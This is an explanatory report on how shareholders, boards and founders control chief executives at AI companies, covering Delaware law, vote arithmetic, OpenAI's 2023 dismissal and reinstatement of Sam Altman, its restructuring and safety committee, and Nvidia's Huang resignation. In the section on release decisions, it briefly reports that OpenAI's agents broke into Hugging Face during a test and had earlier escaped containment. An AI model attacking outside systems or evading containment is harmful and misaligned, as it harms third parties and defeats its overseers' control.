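# Shareholder votes, founder control and the removal of chief executives at AI companies

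## How shareholder votes reach a chief executive

The chief executive of a US company answers to a board of directors, which the shareholders elect. Investors who think a chief executive's conduct is dangerous therefore usually have to act through the directors, and their chances of success depend heavily on who holds the votes. In a single-class company, every common share carries one vote. In a dual-class company, the founders usually keep super-voting shares, which carry more votes each than the shares sold to the public, often ten times as many. A founder's voting power (the fraction of all votes the founder can cast) can then far exceed the founder's economic stake (the fraction of the company's profits and value the founder owns).

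AI companies allocate shareholder votes differently. The founders of Meta and Alphabet hold super-voting shares, as does Elon Musk at SpaceX, while Nvidia and Tesla have one vote per share. Anthropic has a special voting share for its founders and a trust that picks most of its directors. A board with the legal power to remove a chief executive may still be unable to make the removal last if employees, investors or customers oppose it. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days.

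### From shareholder to board to executive

State law mostly decides who runs an American company. About 65% of S&P 500 companies had Delaware charters, or founding documents, as of 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), though SpaceX and Tesla now have Texas charters. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the charter provides otherwise. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching text, calls this perhaps the most important provision in corporate law because it gives power over management to the board, not the stockholders.

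Boards then delegate daily decisions to officers, led by the chief executive. These managers may make deals with the company that benefit themselves, expand it to increase their own power, or overpay themselves. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs. The Congressional Research Service describes shareholder voting as one mechanism meant to limit these costs.

A board can dismiss a chief executive quickly. By default, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, five directors can hold a valid meeting and three of them can dismiss the chief executive. Directors can also act without meeting, but only if they all consent in writing, so a chief executive who sits on the board can block a dismissal by written consent.

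The board cannot take away the executive's seat as a director, because only shareholders can remove a director. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* traces this rule through the 2010 Delaware case *Kurtz v. Holbrook*. A dismissed chief executive may therefore stay on as a director, with a vote and access to the board's discussions. Similarly, a chief executive whom shareholders vote off the board still holds the job of chief executive.

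Companies can change parts of this chain. Delaware law lets a company set out in its bylaws, or internal rules, how it chooses its officers. SpaceX went much further under Texas law. Its charter lets only holders of the class of shares Musk controls remove him as chief executive.

### The steps open to shareholders

Two common arrangements weaken most of the tactics available to shareholders. One is a staggered board, in which directors sit in two or three classes and only one class comes up for election each year. The other is a bar on shareholders calling special meetings, which are held between the annual ones. A Delaware company has little need to write such a bar, because under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*, only the board can call a special meeting unless the charter or bylaws authorize someone else.

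Large investors usually begin by pressing directors privately through calls, meetings and letters, though some of this pressure becomes public. The Council of Institutional Investors' letter *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (June 2026) urged SpaceX to give up its unequal voting structure and asked to meet Musk and the board. The council's US member funds and endowments manage about $5.2 trillion. Such a letter has no legal force, and its influence depends on what the signatories could do next. Investors can still write to a company that has a staggered board or bars special meetings, but both provisions delay the vote they threaten.

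Shareholders can go further by voting against directors, but this may not remove them. Delaware's default is election by plurality, so the nominee with the most votes wins, and an unopposed nominee can win with a single vote. Many large companies have adopted a majority requirement, often with a resignation that the director signs in advance and that takes effect if the vote fails. Without such a resignation, a director who falls short stays in office until shareholders elect a successor. On a staggered board with three classes, only about a third of the directors face election each year, and the chief executive may not be among them. A bar on special meetings matters less here because these votes take place at the annual meeting.

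Investors who campaign for votes against a director can publish their case in a notice of exempt solicitation, a filing for shareholders who are not collecting other people's votes. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, proposed abolishing these notices, alongside a larger change to the rules on shareholder proposals (SEC, 2026).

To take board seats, a challenger nominates a rival slate and asks shareholders for their proxies, the forms by which most of them vote without attending. Federal rules now require a universal proxy card in contested elections, which lists both sides' nominees so that an investor can replace one or two directors without backing the challenger's whole slate. If the entire board stands every year, a challenger can win a majority at one meeting. If a nine-member board is divided into three classes, with one elected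 each year, the challenger can win at most three seats at the first meeting and needs a second to gain a majority. *Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly Used Corporate Classified Board Provision* (2016) puts the gap that a company can impose between annual meetings at 13 months. A challenger who starts just after one annual meeting could therefore wait about two years for a majority, and a bar on special meetings prevents an earlier vote.

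Shareholders can also remove directors before their terms end. In an ordinary Delaware company they need no reason, but they do need a majority of all shares entitled to vote, including those not voted. With a staggered board they need "cause" unless the charter provides otherwise. Delaware courts set the threshold for cause so high that Deal Lawyers (2020) called removal an unrealistic way for a would-be acquirer to gain a board majority. Investors worried about a chief executive would probably fare no better, because a director's continued trust in that executive, even if misguided, falls well short of misconduct.

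To remove directors between annual meetings, shareholders also need a way to act. If they cannot call a special meeting, they may still be able to act by written consent. The Delaware Code's *§ 228. Consent of stockholders or members in lieu of meeting* (2021) allows holders with enough votes to act by signing a document, without a meeting or prior notice, unless the charter forbids it. Where shareholders can do neither, the power to remove directors without cause adds little, because they can use it only at the annual meeting, when an unstaggered board is up for election anyway.

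Finally, investors can sell their shares, which a staggered board cannot prevent. If enough of them sell, the falling price hurts executives paid in stock and may attract a bidder who would replace them. But a staggered board slows a bidder, and a founder with a majority of the votes can reject the bid outright. Sellers also transfer their votes to buyers, who may well object less to the executive's conduct.

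### Why most shareholder proposals do not bind the board

Shareholders generally cannot pass a resolution ordering the board to dismiss the chief executive. Under state law the board manages the company, so an order from shareholders on a management question is usually not a proper subject for their vote. Most proposals are therefore requests, which lawyers call precatory. A board may ignore one that wins 90% support, but it risks angering the shareholders who will vote on its members next spring.

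Federal rules let shareholders with small stakes put requests to a vote. Under Rule 14a-8, set out in the SEC's *Shareholder proposals*, someone who has held $2,000 of a company's shares for three years, or $25,000 for one, can have a proposal of up to 500 words included in the materials the company sends to all its voters. The rule works poorly against a particular executive because a company may exclude proposals that would remove a director mid-term, question a director's competence or character, or deal with ordinary business. Proposals are better suited to changing the company's governance, for example by requesting an independent chair or an end to the staggered board.

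Bylaw amendments are the main exception to the rule that shareholder proposals are only advisory. Shareholders can adopt a bylaw that sets the vote directors need for election, and a Delaware board cannot then repeal it. But in *Kurtz* the court struck down a bylaw that would have shrunk the board, because the bylaw conflicted with the statute on removing directors.

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, the low-cost route for shareholder proposals, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's authority and intrudes on state law. Companies would then have to circulate shareholder proposals only where state law or their own documents required it. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) would also give management more freedom to vote shareholders' proxies on proposals left out of the company's materials, unless a shareholder opts out. *Lobby Day*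 (McRitchie, 2026), a shareholder advocate's case against the plan, objects that this would treat silence as consent. Comments closed on 20 November, and the SEC could take a final vote before the 2027 annual meeting season.

### The arithmetic of extra votes

Each of these steps ends in a vote count. Under Delaware law, each share has one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise. If it does, a legal requirement for a majority of the shares means a majority of the votes.

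Suppose a founder owns a fraction *f* of all shares, each with *k* votes, while every other share has one. Per share outstanding, the founder has *kf* votes and everyone else together has 1 − *f*. The founder's voting power is

*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*)

and it passes one half when *kf* is greater than 1 − *f*, which is to say when *f* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes a share the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%. With one vote a share it is 1/2, and voting power simply equals the economic stake.

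| Founder's economic stake | Voting power, one vote per share | Voting power, ten votes per share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 34.5% |
| 9.1% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 71.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 90.9% |

The formula assumes that nobody else holds super-voting shares and that everybody votes. In practice many small shareholders do not vote, which helps a founder. If the holders of only 80% of the other shares vote, a founder with ten votes a share needs about 7.4% of the company for a majority of the votes cast, and a founder with one vote a share needs about 44%.

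Low turnout protects a single-class founder even more when shareholders try to remove a director, because removal requires a majority of all outstanding votes. If a founder holds 20% of the votes and holders of 80% of the remaining shares vote, those holders have 64% of the total, so the challengers need more than 78% of their votes to pass 50%. A founder can be removed under one share, one vote, but a large minority stake can still make removal very hard.

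Under ratio voting, *f* falls when the company issues new one-vote shares or the founder sells shares, and the founder can eventually lose control. Some charters also contain a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes after a set time or event. By contrast, holders of a class with a fixed share of the vote keep the same say however many shares they own. Anthropic's founders have a voting share fixed at 50.1%. SpaceX combines the two methods. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders, voting separately, also elect 51% of the directors for as long as any Class B share exists. The Council of Institutional Investors objected to both provisions.

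### Controlled companies and fiduciary duty

Stock exchanges normally require a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent, meaning that they have no close ties to management. Controlled companies, in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors, are exempt. FindLaw's *SEC Approves NYSE and NASDAQ Proposals Relating to Director Independence* describes the New York Stock Exchange's version of the exemption, and SpaceX told investors that it would use Nasdaq's. A controlled company also does not need fully independent committees for nominating directors and setting pay. Because the status depends on votes, a single-class company with a 51% owner qualifies, but a company whose founder holds 40% of the vote through super-voting shares does not. The exemption matters because it allows a board to have fewer independent directors, who are the most likely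 to try to restrain a chief executive.

Directors and officers owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and with care, whoever elects them. Controlling shareholders can owe one as well. Under the Delaware Code, they include anyone who holds most of the votes, and anyone who holds at least a third, has managerial authority and in effect has the same power as a majority holder. Shareholders can enforce the duty through a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers. The duty works better against self-dealing than against recklessness. Courts presume that directors made their business decisions in good faith and on an informed basis. In Delaware, controlling shareholders can be liable for damages for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law and improper personal gains, but not for carelessness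 alone. A board that mistakenly keeps a chief executive whom others think dangerous has therefore not breached its duty by that mistake alone. The duty is not ordinarily owed to the public, although the directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects.

### Dangerous to whom

"Dangerous conduct" can mean at least three different things, and the people with a reason to act are not the same in each case.

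Shareholders and directors have the clearest reason to step in when an executive endangers the company's value through fraud, reckless spending or a product that brings ruinous lawsuits, and the law expects them to. The pension funds in the Council of Institutional Investors describe their duty as protecting the retirement savings of millions of workers.

National security risks are mainly a government's concern. An executive might let restricted technology reach a rival state, or make the armed forces depend on a supplier they cannot trust. Officials can respond with export controls, contracts and prosecutions, none of which requires a shareholder vote. Investors may not share the government's concern, since the sales that worry officials can be very profitable.

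Danger to the public covers harm to people who may have no connection with the company, such as victims of an attack carried out with an AI system's help. These people have no votes, but regulators, courts and employees may act for them, and occasionally shareholders do. Around 1951, a shareholder of the Greyhound bus company proposed that it consider ending racially segregated seating in the South. SEC staff decided that this was not a proper subject for a shareholder vote. Later, investors in Dow Chemical asked the company to stop making napalm, which American forces were using in Vietnam. SEC staff let Dow exclude the proposal, and the dispute reached a federal appeals court in 1970. The Congressional Research Service treats both proposals as landmarks in the long debate over whether shareholders may vote on social questions.

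The categories overlap. A disaster that kills outsiders can also bankrupt the company that caused it, which gives investors a strong reason to care. Investors have less reason to care when the executive's conduct is profitable and most of the risk falls on other people.

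## OpenAI: a board that dismissed its chief executive and took him back

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. He had no shareholder votes to protect him. He held no super-voting shares, and he had told the US Senate that May that he owned no equity in the company. OpenAI's investors had no votes either, because a nonprofit controlled the business and the nonprofit's directors chose one another. The board had almost complete legal power over its chief executive, but it reversed the dismissal after four days.

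### The board and its rules

Six people sat on the board. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked for OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of the outsiders held equity in OpenAI. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023 and nobody had replaced them, so four votes were a majority of the full board.

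The nonprofit's bylaws, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with California's charity regulator, made the directors the corporation's only members, the nonprofit counterpart of its only shareholders. As members they elected directors, as directors they appointed officers, and they could remove either with or without cause. Unlike an ordinary board, they could therefore remove a chief executive from the board as well as from the job.

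The bylaws also let a majority of members act by written consent without notice. The rules for directors were stricter. A board meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, and directors could act without meeting only if they all consented in writing. Four of the six could therefore have removed Altman and Brockman from the board by written consent as members and then, as the only directors left, agreed unanimously to dismiss Altman as chief executive. The announcement does not give the procedure that the four followed. OpenAI had also amended the bylaws by then, since the 2017 version capped the board at seven and nine people sat on it in early 2023.

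### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving both jobs because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors said this had hindered their work, but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as an employee. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including the research director, Jakub Pachocki.

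Over the weekend investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied the computers for training its models, but had no seat on the board. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was arranging to buy shares from employees at a valuation of about $86 billion, and press reports suggested that the sale might collapse without Altman. Murati was also working for his return, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

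Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, as Good Morning America later recounted. On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow the two men there unless the whole board resigned and reinstated them. The staff wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed by the morning, and more than 700 had signed by the evening. The signers included Murati and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted it. Reuters reported the same day that some investors were considering a lawsuit against the board.

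Shear, whom the board had chosen, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. Late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced a deal. Altman would return as chief executive and Brockman would also return, but neither would get his board seat back for the time being. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. D'Angelo would stay, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair and by Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman also accepted an outside review of what had happened. Microsoft soon obtained a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in 2024.

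### Why a lawful dismissal failed

Nobody had the legal power to overrule the four directors. The investors could not vote them out, and a lawsuit seemed unlikely to succeed because the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI had told its investors that it would be wise to think of their money as something like a donation.

The staff's threat to leave was much stronger. An AI developer is worth little without its researchers, and Microsoft's offer made it easy for the staff to move together to a company that already had the computers and the rights to much of OpenAI's technology. By offering to hire them, Microsoft did more to reverse the dismissal than it could have done as an investor.

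The directors could still have refused to reinstate Altman and let the employees leave. According to the staff letter, they had told managers that allowing OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with the mission. They chose instead to negotiate his return, and the terms suggest that their legal position gave them some bargaining power. Altman gave up his board seat and accepted an investigation, which a founder with a majority of the votes could have avoided by replacing the directors.

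It is hard to tell how much of the revolt the board caused. The directors gave no public explanation beyond one sentence about candour, and they could not satisfy even the chief executive they had just appointed. If they had prepared written findings and a successor, more of the staff might have supported them. But even with a fuller explanation, many employees would still have stood to make a great deal of money from the share sale.

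The claim that a chief executive without super-voting shares is easy to remove is therefore about half right for OpenAI. Four people removed Altman in a day, and he could not have stopped them by voting. But keeping him out required the cooperation of staff, a major supplier and an interim chief executive, none of whom the board controlled. OpenAI is also an imperfect test of one share, one vote, because its investors had no votes. Nvidia, where Jensen Huang left and returned within twelve days in November 2026, is a closer test.

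### What the review and the former directors said

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board had described its reasons accurately and that it had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They criticised the directors for moving fast, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They also found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

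WilmerHale also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Good Morning America reported this as a finding that his removal wasn't warranted, which is a stronger claim, because a board can lawfully dismiss a chief executive it isn't obliged to dismiss. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal.

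After the review, the new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat, less than four months after he lost it. The findings deserve some caution, because a committee of the board formed in the settlement commissioned the review, and OpenAI released only a summary.

Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor responded by citing WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not driven the decision. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a board can have no safety concerns about any particular product and still conclude that it cannot oversee safety if it doubts what the chief executive tells it.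 Toner also said that employees had signed the staff letter because they believed the company would collapse unless Altman returned, and because some feared retaliation if they did not support him. She and McCauley argued in *The Economist* the same month that AI companies' self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it and Altman in 2024. In an October 2025 deposition for that lawsuit, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence had come from Murati. He said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. By his account, the board departures earlier in 2023 created the majority that the bylaws required.

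Musk's suit sought to remove Altman as chief executive by court order, without votes, and to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Fortune, 2026). The outcome did not settle whether Altman should run the company or whether the board had been right in 2023.

### The structure since October 2025

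On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that gave its investors ordinary shares. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, intervened.

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N, regardless of the size of its economic stake. These shares carry the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists who held the ordinary equity when the restructuring closed. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former employee, describes what the company's charter lets other shareholders do in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

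| Holder | Economic stake, October 2025 | Power over directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | Appoints all of them and can remove any of them |
| Microsoft | About 27% | Can vote with other shareholders to remove some |
| Current and former employees, other investors | 47% | Can vote with other shareholders to remove some |

Shareholders have only a narrow power to remove directors. Removal takes a two-thirds vote, and shareholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the directors in any twelve months, which would have been two of the seven on the board at closing. If the threshold is two-thirds of all shares and the Foundation votes its 26% against, about nine-tenths of the other 74% would have to vote in favour, and the removal would fail without Microsoft's support. If the removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

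Not For Private Gain is instead concerned that investors might use this power against directors who put the mission ahead of profit. The group accepts that the cap on removals and the Foundation's own shares prevent the worst abuse, but still thinks the power weakens the nonprofit's control.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to the restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. A majority of these directors must be independent. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to any material reduction in its Class N rights. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*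 (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The attorney general can therefore go to court for people outside the company if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties, a protection that shareholder votes do not provide.

The main concern about the structure is that the Foundation and OpenAI Group have nearly the same directors. At closing, every Foundation director, including Altman, also sat on OpenAI Group's board, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the two boards virtually identical and their members largely deferential to Altman. If the Foundation's directors used their power to replace OpenAI Group's board, they would mostly be replacing themselves. OpenAI's stated reason for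 the overlap is that it avoids fragmented governance and lets the mission and commercial success advance together.

Not For Private Gain argued that if most Foundation directors were loyal mainly to the business, the Class N shares would chiefly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group noted a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering powers like those of the Class N shares as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk. On this reading, Class N shares work rather like a founder's super-voting shares, except that a board holds them.

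Both states required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but had put them on both boards, and that both men run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Later that month the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that Christiano sits only on the Foundation's board and observes OpenAI Group's board without a vote. Two directors out of about ten are a modest check on the business, though they can at least disagree with it without also having to run it.

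### Who decides whether to release a model

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then normally decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains.

The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. It can require changes or halt a release even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds, and the California Attorney General required OpenAI to give the committee an effective right of approval by contract. Because the committee can stop one dangerous act without removing the chief executive, its intervention is less likely than a dismissal to set off a revolt like the one in 2023.

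Some evidence suggests that the committee uses this power. Kolter testified in the Musk trial that it had formally asked for delays to models twice, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He said the committee had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain called this testimony encouraging but noted that OpenAI had not disclosed when or why the committee acted. These delays do not show what would happen if the committee blocked a release on which the company's revenue depended.

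A veto over releases would not have prevented the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because OpenAI's agents attacked the platform during a test of an unreleased model. The attorneys general also gave the committee oversight of model development, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's rights. It is also not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the agents. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee, made up of part-time directors, had its own staff for overseeing the business.

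### Shareholders' doubts about Altman in 2026

In April 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some shareholders were privately questioning whether Altman should lead OpenAI through a stock market listing. According to The Decoder's *Some OpenAI shareholders reportedly question whether Altman can steer the company*, the planned valuation was about $850 billion, and Taylor had been mentioned as a possible successor. Taylor, who chairs both boards, replied that Altman was "uniquely qualified to be leading this company". Major investors also publicly supported Altman.

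The concern was mostly about Altman's private investments, which Oninvest's *Some OpenAI shareholders ponder replacing Altman ahead of IPO* describes in more detail. In 2021 he put $375 million into Helion, a nuclear fusion company, and much of his fortune was invested in it. When Helion later sought $1 billion, he proposed that OpenAI provide about half. OpenAI declined but agreed to a deal that lets it buy Helion's power in future. Altman also suggested that OpenAI buy control of Stoke Space, a rocket company in which his family office holds a stake, and some OpenAI directors did not know about the talks. He left Helion's board in March 2026.

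Such dealings could cost shareholders money. The *Journal* reported that potential conflicts of interest had also contributed to Altman's dismissal in 2023, since some directors felt unable to judge how much he gained from OpenAI's dealings with private companies he had invested in. WilmerHale's summary does not list such conflicts among the causes, though they might fall under the loss of trust. The new board strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy in 2024.

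The dissatisfied shareholders had few options. They could not nominate directors, and the person they reportedly favoured as a successor was publicly backing Altman. They could have threatened to withhold money, which OpenAI needs because of its large losses, but other investors were willing to supply it. Altman was still chief executive in November 2026.

### The planned listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, as Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026) reported. In September Altman ruled out going public that year, saying it was an "ill-advised moment" because of events in AI safety (Ma, 2026). He defended the company's complicated structure by saying that OpenAI must be able to make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest. He had already told a podcast in December 2025 that he was "0%" excited about running a listed company (Fortune, 2025).

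OpenAI filed its draft prospectus confidentially and had disclosed no voting terms for Altman or the Foundation when he spoke. Not For Private Gain asked the company that month to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. They would survive under the existing terms, unless the Foundation agreed to give them up. Those terms would also make it difficult to give Altman super-voting shares quietly, because OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to create almost any new stock that votes on directors, and the attorneys general would get advance notice of a change that took away the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors.

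The Foundation could also keep control after selling its whole economic stake. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, warn investors of this. They belong to a coalition that wants the SEC to hold up the listing until OpenAI discloses such risks. A founder with ten-vote shares can lose control by selling too many of them, but Class N has no such threshold. This is worse for investors than the terms most dual-class companies offer, although the Foundation, unlike a founder, has a legal duty to use its power for a charitable purpose.

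### What dismissing Altman would take now

If OpenAI Group follows Delaware's default rules, a majority of the directors at a valid meeting could still dismiss Altman. If they refused, the Foundation's board could replace them with directors who would. That would require most of the Foundation's directors to act against a board on which nearly all of them also sit.

Some of the obstacles the board faced in 2023 would be smaller now. Directors must now ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions, so they could more easily defend a dismissal on safety grounds. They also have regular contact with two attorneys general who might support them publicly. But employees would still be free to leave, and employees and other investors now hold ordinary shares that could fall sharply in value if Altman left.

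A stock market listing would add a daily share price to these pressures but give public investors little say over who runs OpenAI. If the present terms stay in place, investors could remove a few directors at most, and the Foundation would appoint the replacements.

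## Nvidia: a founder without extra votes who left and returned in twelve days

Nvidia is the dominant maker of AI chips. Jensen Huang co-founded it in 1993 and led it for 33 years until he resigned in November 2026. The board's chair said the directors did not intend to bring him back, but six days later they voted unanimously to do so. Unlike OpenAI's investors in 2023, Nvidia's shareholders elect the whole board.

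### Huang's 3.6% of the votes

Before each annual meeting, a listed company sends shareholders a proxy statement, which lists the shares its directors and largest investors own. Nvidia's 2026 statement lists Huang as the beneficial owner of 870,604,104 shares on 23 March, or 3.58% of the total, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Proxy Rules Set Conditions for Any Jensen Huang Board Nomination* (2026). Beneficial ownership includes shares that he can vote or sell even if a trust or another entity holds them. Each share carries one vote, so his economic stake and voting power were both about 3.6%.

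Super-voting shares at the usual ratio of ten votes each would not have given him control either. His stake would have carried about 27% of the vote, and he would have needed about 27 votes a share for a majority. He also had no staggered board to protect him. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's Board Is Reportedly Weighing a Shake-Up*, gives the June 2026 vote for all eleven directors, so the whole board stood at once.

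### Reports, an investigation and a resignation

The scandal had lasted two weeks when Huang left, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chair says the board will not rehire Huang as CEO* (2026), a Reuters report, describes affairs with two Nvidia employees and a Chinese businesswoman. US intelligence agencies were trying to determine how close the businesswoman was to China's Ministry of State Security and what she might have passed to Beijing. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), and China denies running an espionage operation against him.

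Relationships with employees could breach the company's code of conduct. The suspected link to Chinese intelligence also raised a national security question for the directors, because US export controls restrict the chips Nvidia may sell to China and Huang had pushed to export more there.

On Sunday 8 November Nvidia announced that a committee of independent directors would oversee an investigation. The board said it had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised, and that it had confidence in Huang. Huang apologised to employees the same day, in *A Message to Our Company*, for being unfaithful to his wife. He promised to cooperate with the investigation and said he was committed to supporting America's national security.

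*Nvidia investors rush to keep Jensen despite private disappointment* (Mills, 2026) reported on 9 November that investors were already campaigning to stop the board from ousting Huang. The next day, Nvidia's independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to conduct the investigation. President Trump said that week that the FBI was looking into Huang's romantic and business ties with the woman, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns, board of directors announce* (2026).

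Nvidia announced on Thursday 12 November that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director. It gave no reason. The company dated the resignation in a securities filing to 11 November, when the board accepted it. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive. The board also appointed its first chair, Harvey Jones, who had once run the chip-design software company Synopsys.

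It is not clear how far the board forced Huang out. The Hitavada's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan* (2026) reported that Jones later said Huang had resigned voluntarily, "after disclosure of personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct". CBS News reported that the board had been preparing to oust him. Both accounts can be true, since an executive who expects to lose the job has good reason to resign first. The directors accepted Huang's resignation three days after stating their confidence in him, and Jones's wording suggests that they learned something new about Huang's conduct in between.

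By resigning, he also gave up his board seat, which the directors could not have taken from him. If they had only dismissed him as chief executive, he could have kept his vote on the board until the next annual meeting.

### The campaign to bring him back

On Friday 13 November two investment firms, Altimeter Capital and Atreides Management, published a letter asking the board for a slow and deliberate search that left open "the potential return of Jensen Huang". Ya Libnan's *Nvidia board urged to consider 'potential return of Jensen Huang'* (2026) calls them major shareholders and puts their combined holding on 30 June at about $2.13 billion. That was about 10.7 million shares, or 0.04% of the votes, and Huang held about 80 times as many. The firms therefore had little voting power with which to threaten the board, and they did not demand his reinstatement. They accepted that the board could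 decide against Huang once it had all the facts, according to Kim's Korean report on the campaign, *"젠슨 황 돌아와야" 외친 엔비디아 투자자들* (2026).

Kim also reports that about 110,000 people had signed an online petition, Stand With Jensen, including about 60,000 shareholders and 5,000 employees. Signers included Elon Musk, Tim Sweeney of Epic Games and Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Musk, whose companies buy Nvidia's chips, wrote that many of Nvidia's supply deals rested on a handshake with Huang and that it would lose at least some critical ones without him. The employees who signed were a minority of a workforce in the tens of thousands, and employees give up much less by signing a petition than by resigning, which nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to do in 2023.

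The board resisted at first. On Tuesday 17 November Huang said he would be honoured to return if the directors thought it best. Hours later, Jones opened an investor call by saying the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". He refused to take questions on the subject, and the analysts did not press the company about its business in China and Singapore, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback*. By then the board had hired a search firm. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Huang a 9% chance of becoming the next chief executive, behind two other candidates.

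On the same call, Kress reported that quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion, and forecast $130 billion for the next quarter. She said leaders from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes Nvidia's chips, were in the office and "fully engaged in helping us". None of this supported Musk's warning about lost deals, although a few days was too short to test it.

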